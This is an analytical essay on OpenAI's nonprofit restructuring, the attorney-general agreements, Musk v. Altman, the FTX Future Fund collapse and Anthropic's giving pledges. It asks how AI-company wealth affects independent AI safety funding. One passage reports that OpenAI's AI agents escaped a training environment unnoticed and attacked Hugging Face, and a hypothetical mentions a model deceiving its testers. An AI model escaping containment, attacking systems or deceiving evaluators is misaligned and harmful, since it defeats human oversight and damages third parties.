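OpenAI revised the plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered a petition that nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had sent to California on 9 April. The lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Their statement was correct by then, but the petitioners had written while the December plan was still in place.

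The lawyers argued mainly that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without far more money. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because it did not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had insisted on changes to its structure. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

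OpenAI's lawyers also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They said that when the nonprofit transferred property to the subsidiary in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuation put at fair market value. Since then, the nonprofit's assets had consisted mainly of its financial interests in the company, which it still owned. The lawyers acknowledged that employees and investors had gained, but said OpenAI needed to reward them to attract talent and capital. They compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation's control of the company that develops the Firefox browser.

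The comparison shows that a charity may own a business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, with no outside shareholders. The argument about assets also does not answer the coalition's main objection, because a charity can receive a fair price for everything it transfers and still lose the power it needs to carry out its purpose.

In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why the revised plan might not preserve that power. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public purpose, the interests of people it affects and the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same duty. Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and the coalition found no reported case in which any had done so. It therefore asked the attorneys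 general to require the company's founding documents to put the mission first.

### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached a similar agreement the day before. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists three results of the negotiations: charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose, safety would have priority, and OpenAI would stay in California.

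California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in detail. The first one concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters, but the more important ones cover four subjects:

- **Control.** The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them. The company also needs its approval to change the mission or sell the business.
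- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- **Independence.** The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings. The nonprofit had one year to ensure that at least one more of its directors served only on its own board. Most of the company's directors must be independent.
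- **Oversight.** The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a sale of control.

The company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

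Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the mission. Its comparison of the three structures can be summarised as follows:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
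| What does the nonprofit control? | The company's management | Nothing | Appointments to the board, and safety decisions |
| Who gets profits above the caps? | The nonprofit | Investors, as the caps would go | Investors, as the caps are gone |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop and assist apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but it is not in the company's certificate |

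The rule on safety decisions is the strongest of the new terms. It plainly covers a decision to delay a dangerous model, but it may not cover a decision to lobby against a law that would require such delays. In that case, the directors could weigh shareholders' profits when deciding whether to lobby. The committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

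The nonprofit does not fully control the board. Only it can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares. If each share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, shareholders with about 90% of the remaining 74% would have to support it. That would be difficult but possible if a director's caution were costing every other investor money.

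A more immediate weakness is that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties. It also lets the company's board decide whether a director has an interest that could compromise their judgement, so directors assess their own colleagues.

Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on information OpenAI supplied, and reserved all his rights. Neither he nor the other attorney general ruled that it was lawful. The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify him before weakening the nonprofit's control further, but not to get his consent, so he might have to go to court to prevent it.

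### What the nonprofit gave up and received

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, as well as a stake that news reports had put at about 2%.

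It is hard to tell whether this was a good exchange, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the full details of the caps nor the size of the warrant. The following figures are invented. Suppose the caps would have allowed investors and employees a total of $300 billion. Leaving out the warrant and the old 2% stake, the nonprofit would receive:

| Total returns from the company | Under the caps | With 26% of the shares |
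|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the shares are better for the charity if the company earns less than about $405 billion, and the caps are better above that. The founders designed the caps for the case in which AGI creates extraordinary wealth, which is also when the public would lose most from the exchange. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

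The warrant might also encourage haste, because it pays out only if the company grows very fast, and the nonprofit that would benefit is also supposed to stop unsafe releases.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit arm. He had donated $38 million over several years. In 2023 he started a competing AI company, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had abandoned the purpose for which he gave the money and had profited from doing so. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them.

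The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit and left the charity as a shell. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and was now trying to damage a competitor. It also argued that his donations came with no conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

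If Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

On 18 May, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for longer. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

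The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The time limit applied to Musk's own claims, and the verdict did not determine what an attorney general could do.

The trial also produced evidence about directors' business interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, lists several examples. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

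The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The examples show that directors stood to gain, but not that OpenAI overpaid or that those directors took part in the decisions. They also raise doubts about the test for independence, since OpenAI's 2025 letter lists both D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

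### The first year under the agreement

The critics published their report card a year after the restructuring. They concluded that, on governance, OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July 2026.

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the two exceptions. The foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who served only the nonprofit. The critics saw the appointment as a public relations move during an uproar about OpenAI's safety. The timing may well have been convenient, but Christiano clearly has the relevant expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director. He is an experienced AI safety researcher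 who helped assess MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy and later worked at OpenAI. Still, the nine directors with two roles can easily outvote him and Kolter.

The report card's first criticism on safety is that OpenAI removed the word "safe" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The subsidiary's old operating agreement referred to ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation now gives its mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

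The change matters less legally than it sounds. The purpose in the 2020 certificate of incorporation, as quoted by the coalition, did not include the word "safe" either, and the attorneys general insisted that this purpose stay the same. Delaware describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and the agreements contain the specific safety duties. But organisations also use mission statements to show staff and the public what they care about, and this was an odd time to make OpenAI's less explicit about safety.

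The report card also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its summary implies that all four closures followed the restructuring, but according to its details they took place over about two years, so some must have come earlier. The report card also claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources, but the memorandum contains no such term. Not For Private Gain had recommended one because a few part-time directors can hardly supervise thousands of employees, and the omission seems serious.

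The most worrying evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents, which had escaped unnoticed from a training environment. California's attorney general is investigating. OpenAI had told California in 2025 that safety was a "top priority" and that it led the industry in safety practices. After the attack, it disclosed several other safety incidents and wrote to California's governor supporting stronger legal requirements, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

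An attack like this does not prove that the charity's directors breached their duties, since even a careful board can miss a technical failure. An investigator would want to know whether the committee had the information to see the danger, and whether it would have acted on that information.

In June 2026, just after OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, 42 state attorneys general began a separate investigation into how it treats its users and their data. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI is cooperating. This investigation is meant to protect consumers and has little to do with charity law, whereas Bonta and Jennings also have to make sure that a charity keeps to its purpose.

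### The foundation's money and programmes

On 1 December 2026, the New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing, which it had obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation had more assets than Harvard or the Gates Foundation.

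OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its assets, though it had held the new shares for only two months. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit. It has described itself as a public charity, and the rule does not apply to public charities.

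The foundation's giving has since grown quickly. It approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. At the time of the restructuring, OpenAI promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience but set no deadline for spending it.

The foundation now has three programmes. One uses AI to speed up the search for diagnostics, treatments and cures, and another helps communities and nonprofits benefit from AI. The third, AI resilience, supports "practical technical solutions" that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. It is the closest of the three to AI safety, but it is broader. For example, a project that helps hospitals defend against AI-assisted hackers would probably count as resilience even if it did nothing to keep an AI system under human control.

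The foundation's wealth could make it an enormous funder of AI safety, but its shares in OpenAI give it an unusual conflict of interest. Suppose an outside laboratory asks it for $5 million to look for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models. A serious discovery would be useful to the public, but might delay a product and lower the value of those shares. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the foundation may favour grants that help OpenAI commercially, such as training unemployed people to use ChatGPT. Outside reviewers with no stake in OpenAI could reduce both risks.

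### Building AI, controlling a developer and making grants

OpenAI maintains that all these activities serve one mission. Each could, but they benefit the public in different ways, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The case for developing AI rests partly on the benefits of its products. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT, many of them for free, and that its technology helped blind people and students. These benefits are real, but Google also offers free AI products without being a charity. The IRS has refused charitable status to software groups whose work looked like ordinary commercial development, even when they gave their code away.

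OpenAI's stronger argument is that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, humanity may be better off if the builder has a charitable mission. But this holds only if the mission leads OpenAI to make different decisions from its competitors, such as holding back a profitable model that is not safe enough. The public benefit of developing AI therefore depends heavily on whether the nonprofit's control is effective.

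The foundation's control of OpenAI is valuable mainly when using it would cost the foundation money. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee is considering a six-month delay that would reduce the company's value by 5%. Based on their value at the end of 2025, the foundation's shares would lose about $7 billion, roughly 170 times what the foundation gave away that year. A director who thinks mainly about grants might see this as $7 billion less for curing diseases, while one who thinks about the danger might consider the money irrelevant.

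The agreements favour the second director. On safety and security, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, including the foundation's. But money for medical research can also be described as part of the mission, and the nine people who serve on both boards have to keep these considerations apart. This is a good reason to have more directors who serve only the nonprofit.

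Grants are easier to assess because the foundation can compare medical projects with one another and later check whether a treatment worked. It could do a great deal of good through grants even if its control over the company achieved nothing. But a new cancer drug would not make up for the release of a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and the donors who gave $130.5 million for safe and beneficial AGI could have given to cancer research directly.

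The OpenAI Foundation could easily have a greater effect on AI safety by using its control of OpenAI well than through all its grants. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million largely for the influence that came with one board seat. The foundation can appoint the entire board of a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Outsiders have little way of knowing how well the committee uses its power to halt releases. If it never halts one, the models may have been safe, the company may have fixed the problems beforehand, or the committee may have been too weak to object. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require written reasons, recorded at the time, for each important safety decision. The two attorneys general, who represent humanity in this matter, could then use those records to see whether the directors had considered anything besides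 the mission.

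## Gifts from FTX and from AI company shareholders

Like the OpenAI Foundation, many shareholders in other AI companies owe their wealth to AI. These shareholders are about to give a great deal, and some of that money will pay for work that criticises those companies. AI safety has relied on a risky source of funding before. In 2022 one of its largest donors was the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. The source of a gift affects whether a charity can keep the money and how freely it can criticise the donor, even if it doesn't change the research.

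### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was the main donor to the FTX Foundation. In February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

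The FTX Future Fund thought that large funders often miss good projects because they never hear about them, so it tried regranting, which let outsiders choose many of its grants. It began with 21 regrantors, most of whom had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. They had to find projects and deal with the recipients themselves. The fund mainly wanted to back new projects, so it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruists already supported.

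A regrantor seldom had to convince the staff that a project was the best use of the money. The staff mostly checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status, and usually answered within 72 hours. These checks did not cover the source of the money.

By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors. It also held an open call for applications, which lasted three weeks and attracted over 1,700 applicants, of whom about 4% received money. The staff found some projects on their own. By mid-June, less than four months after the launch, the fund had made 262 grants and investments:

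| Chosen by | All grants | Amount | AI grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Regrantors chose nearly four fifths of the AI grants, which averaged about $180,000 each. This suggests that regranting suited a field where many opportunities were individual researchers or small new groups. But the figures measure only how fast the money moved. The fund had planned to review grant quality more systematically after October, but it collapsed in November.

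The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether its own staff later supported the same projects. Rewarding volume gave regrantors a reason to spend even when they lacked very good ideas. The fund also kept the list of regrantors private. Publishing it would have exposed them to flattery and tailored applications, but secrecy made favouritism harder to spot and gave an advantage to applicants who already knew regrantors.

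### The collapse and the claims on grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, warning in an open letter of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Charities that had hired people relying on those grants had to find the money elsewhere. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Charities that had already received their money could have to repay it, even if they knew nothing about the fraud. When a company goes bankrupt, American law lets the people managing its remaining assets recover some of the payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company received nothing of equal value in return.

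Suppose a charity received $100,000 from FTX and spent $60,000 of it on a researcher's salary before a claim arrived. To repay the full amount, the charity would have to find $60,000 elsewhere. If it used other people's donations, those donors would in effect have paid for the research that FTX was supposed to fund.

By 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. Its lawyers thought the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters asking for it back.

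Effective Ventures, which then housed several effective altruist organisations, including 80,000 Hours, consisted of a British charity and an American one. In December 2023 it announced that the two had paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money came either from FTX itself or from donors who had agreed to let the charities use their gifts for this purpose. A commenter on a forum thread of Habryka's guessed that the American charity had settled because it had no viable defence for the 2022 gifts, and repayment in full is consistent with that.

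The recoveries also complicate any estimate of how much good the grants did. A paper on AI safety is equally useful whoever paid for it, but a regrantor who compared one project with another was treating the money as Bankman-Fried's to give, when FTX could not repay its customers. Those customers had never agreed to support AI research, and some were probably poorer than the researchers.

### The inquiry into Effective Ventures

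The British charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, explained in a press release that the Commission wanted to make sure the charity had protected itself against financial or reputational damage. The inquiry did not examine whether effective altruism or AI safety was a good use of money.

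According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the charity held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund. The remaining trustees excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy and set the FTX money aside. They also obtained from the National Crime Agency a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who suspect that property they intend to deal with came from crime. After taking independent legal advice, the charity returned about $4.2 million as its part of the settlement.

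The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, but was more critical of how the charity had been run before then. Two trustees also worked with the donor, and it was unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and employees had no formal training in identifying or reporting them. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity had also neglected its financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

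Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money went unmanaged or that any trustee acted against the charity's interests. The two connected trustees resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and pointed out that it had begun its reforms before the inquiry. "No wrongdoing" is a fair but generous description of the outcome, since the Commission thought the lack of a formal process had exposed the charity to risk.

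### What trustees should check

The inquiry report contains no finding on whether the trustees had vetted FTX properly before accepting its money. But the Commission had published guidance on this years earlier, in *Chapter 2* (2011), a guide to due diligence. Its principle is "know your donor", and the Commission expects more effort for larger gifts and riskier donors. Trustees don't have to investigate coins in a collection box, but before accepting a large gift they should take reasonable steps to find out who the donor is, what the donor's business does, where the money comes from and whether the gift comes with conditions. If people have raised public concerns about the business, trustees should do more to verify the source of the money. They should also consider whether the gift might compromise the charity's independence.

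For FTX, this would have meant finding out which companies supplied the foundation's money, who controlled them and whether they kept reliable accounts. The trustees had reason to look harder at an offshore exchange for volatile cryptocurrencies than at a supermarket chain. Only trustees with no role at the FTX Foundation should have made the assessment.

These checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud. Professional investors had much better access to FTX and still invested large sums in it. Trustees must take reasonable care, but they are not required to detect every well-hidden crime. Even without suspecting a crime, however, they could have seen that a cryptocurrency exchange might fail. A charity that kept some of the money in reserve and did not hire staff on the basis of unpaid pledges would have been better protected, whether FTX failed because of fraud or bad luck.

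In March 2024 the Commission added guidance on refusing and returning gifts. A charity must refuse money from an illegal source and will probably have to refuse a gift that would undermine its independence, according to Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation*. UK Fundraising's *Commission issues new guidance on accepting, refusing, or returning donations* explains that trustees must weigh what the charity would lose by refusing a gift, such as money for its services, against what it might lose by accepting it, such as other supporters.

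### Anthropic's pledges

Four years later, AI safety groups are again hoping for very large gifts from a new technology fortune. Nothing suggests that this one came from fraud. But it too depends heavily on the value of a few companies, and effective altruists are "still reckoning" with Bankman-Fried's downfall, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

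In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, KQED reports. At that valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* had put the pledge at $48 billion in October, based on Anthropic's previous valuation, while Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) calculated that it would be worth $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion.

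The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. At a baseline of $1 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth $50 billion. If Anthropic's value rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7%, worth $105 billion.

Much less is known about who will control this money. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a 501(c)(3) organisation. Anthropic says this structure will let it switch between forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

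A company normally controls a subsidiary that it wholly owns, so Anthropic's directors will presumably make the final decisions about the fund. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation appoints the company's directors. Anthropic has written that the main forms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. That may help, but the announcement does not give the trust a role in the fund. Charity law usually would not protect shares that a for-profit company holds through a subsidiary, and an attorney general could normally intervene only once the money had reached a charity.

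It is also unclear how much of the fund's money will go to AI safety. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that campaign for stricter AI laws can expect little from it.

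Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Many employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches their donations. It gave three shares for every share early employees donated, so someone who donated $1 million in shares directed $4 million in all. About half of the staff take part in matching, and the pledges and the fund together cover roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares are worth about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

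These donors have different interests. Alexander Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of this money Coefficient Giving would receive, because the donors are a collection of individuals. Some care more about animals than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that a campaign against factory farming by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised $2.3 million, and that Patel helped organise informal dinners on the subject at AI companies.

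Pillai regards this corporate giving as reputation management by companies that expect the public to blame them for unemployment and for the resources their data centres use. This may be partly true, but a mosquito net prevents malaria whatever the donor's motive. Motives matter more when a charity's job is to find fault with the donor's company, because a donor who wants a better reputation has good reason to fund something else.

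### The $40 billion forecast

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He based this on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, so the new money would increase that total by about 6%.

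The forecast depends on both companies listing successfully, and Anthropic has now done so. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that it is a projection from a model and that nobody has committed to it. The shares also have to keep their value, and donors have to turn their pledges into grants fairly quickly. A rate of 10% a year is twice what American private foundations generally have to pay out. The philanthropy adviser who wrote Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects the new donors to end up closer to the minimum, as earlier ones did. The difference is large:

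| | Donors spend 10% a year | Donors spend 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assets keep their value ($370 billion) | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Assets fall by 80% ($74 billion) | $7.4 billion | $3.7 billion |

The forecast covers giving to every cause, including universities, hospitals and the arts, but even a small share would greatly increase AI safety funding. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, about as much as Manifund's thirteen funders expected to give it in 2026.

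It may be hard to spend so much money well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that the new capital could support the equivalent of 100 GiveWells and will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. Paying it out more slowly would give organisations time to hire but leave more of the money exposed to the stock market.

### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

Redwood Research received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI brought it in as one of the two main outside groups analysing the attack on Hugging Face. Having a large source of income other than OpenAI made it easier for Redwood to deliver bad news.

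But that income has some ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor along with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Smith calls the organisation a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". If Anthropic shareholders did come to supply most of its money, they would be paying for Redwood's work whenever it examined OpenAI, a competitor, or Anthropic, the company their fortunes depend on.

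Suppose a donor with $2 billion in Anthropic shares gives a laboratory $20 million a year. The laboratory finds that Anthropic's newest model can deceive its testers, and the news lowers the share price by 3%. The donor loses $60 million on paper, three times the annual gift. Many donors would still want the laboratory to publish, since they gave because they feared such models. But the researchers know who funds their salaries and might soften a conclusion without being asked. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Redwood.

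A fall in share prices could also do damage, even if donors apply no pressure. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because money for it will rise and fall with the shares of the companies under scrutiny. This overstates the position today, because Redwood has already been awarded its grant and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Stan's claim will become more accurate as AI shareholders supply more of the money.

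An invented funder with $1 billion shows what a crash could do. It gives away 10% of its assets each year and has promised its grantees $60 million for next year. Then AI shares fall by 80%:

| Share of assets in AI companies | Assets after the fall | 10% of what is left | Assets if AI shares had doubled instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $280 million | $28 million | $1.9 billion |
| 30% | $760 million | $76 million | $1.3 billion |

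If 30% of its money is in AI shares, the funder can keep its promises and still has $16 million for new projects, but if 90% is, it falls $32 million short. It could break its 10% rule and pay the full $60 million, but that would use more than a fifth of its remaining money, and it would have to sell five times as many shares as before to raise the same amount. The shares would have to rise fivefold to return to their old price.

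The timing could be particularly bad if an accident caused the crash. If an AI system did serious damage, investors might sell AI shares because they expected lawsuits and strict regulation. Governments and the public would want independent experts to find out what had gone wrong just as the experts' funders were cutting back. The companies would probably be cutting costs too, perhaps by shrinking their own safety teams.

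### Possible safeguards

Funders can protect themselves against a crash most simply by selling most of their AI shares and buying a mix of other assets. American charities can generally sell donated shares without paying capital gains tax, so it is usually cheaper for the charity to sell than for the donor. But insiders often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, and some donors will not want to sell because they expect the price to keep rising.

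A more serious argument for keeping some of the shares is that they may give a funder more to spend when money is most needed. If AI advances faster than expected, AI companies will probably become more valuable just as the danger grows. This works only if danger and share prices rise together, which they would not do in the case of the accident, so it is a reason to hold some AI shares but not 90%.

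Another safeguard is an endowment, a fund that a charity invests so that it can spend the returns. At a return of 4%, a laboratory needs $125 million to receive $5 million a year indefinitely. It could then criticise any company without worrying about its next grant, provided it did not invest the endowment in AI shares. But the donor has to give 25 years' worth of funding at once, and if transformative AI is only a few years away, much of the money may reach the laboratory too late. Paying $20 million in advance for four years of work would cost much less and give the laboratory some of the same freedom.

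Shareholders could leave the choice of grantees to others, which an endowment alone does not ensure. In an arm's-length fund, donors give up their shares for good, and trustees with no stake in any AI company decide who gets the money. Anthropic's fund, as announced, is not at arm's length, because the company owns it. Some funders use panels of evaluators, which creates a little distance, but a funder can still move money away from an evaluator whose choices it dislikes. Even independent trustees might avoid offending donors if they hoped for another gift, so it would be best to transfer the money all at once.

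An organisation that examines AI companies can also refuse their money. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, an English charity might even have to refuse a gift that would undermine its independence. But it is hard to decide which gifts count as company money. If an early Anthropic employee directs $4 million in matched shares to a laboratory, $3 million of that came from Anthropic. A strict rule would exclude such gifts, and with them much of the money about to become available. A cap would exclude less of it. For example, a laboratory might accept no more than 10% of its income from people with a large stake in any company it examines.

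Taxes could also pay for scrutiny, and they depend much less on AI share prices. Governments in several countries already run AI safety institutes. But Berger told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and he sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise that regulators can hire later.

### Donors who know the technology

Some people think wealth from AI companies is a good source of AI safety funding because the donors understand the subject. According to Asterisk, most of its editors' peers believe Silicon Valley is especially well placed to do good with its wealth. An engineer who has trained large models can often tell whether a proposed experiment would work, and may know which young researchers are unusually capable. Outside experts can be slow to see such things. For example, the academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 found it hard to judge work that hardly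 anyone else was doing.

Asterisk's editors are less convinced and think the technology industry has a mixed record, especially with windfalls. The Geneva Global article calls the belief that AI donors know how to give better a bias that goes back decades in Silicon Valley. Knowing how to build a model is not much help in deciding how to support people who have lost their jobs. AI company employees may be at a disadvantage in judging whether their employer is moving too fast, since people who thought so are less likely to have joined or stayed, and those who stayed have most of their savings in its shares.

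The FTX case partly supports both sides. Regrantors used their knowledge of the field to find dozens of small AI projects that a central office might have missed. But two trustees of Effective Ventures were about as close to the donor as anyone outside the company could be, and there is no sign that this gave the charity any warning. Their closeness mainly made it harder to tell whose interests they were serving.

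Donors who work in AI are therefore probably most useful as advisers on technical research. Their expertise is still relevant to grants for investigating their own company or advocating legal restraints on it, but someone without shares in the company should decide whether to make those grants.

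## The dispute over whether AI safety philanthropy serves the public

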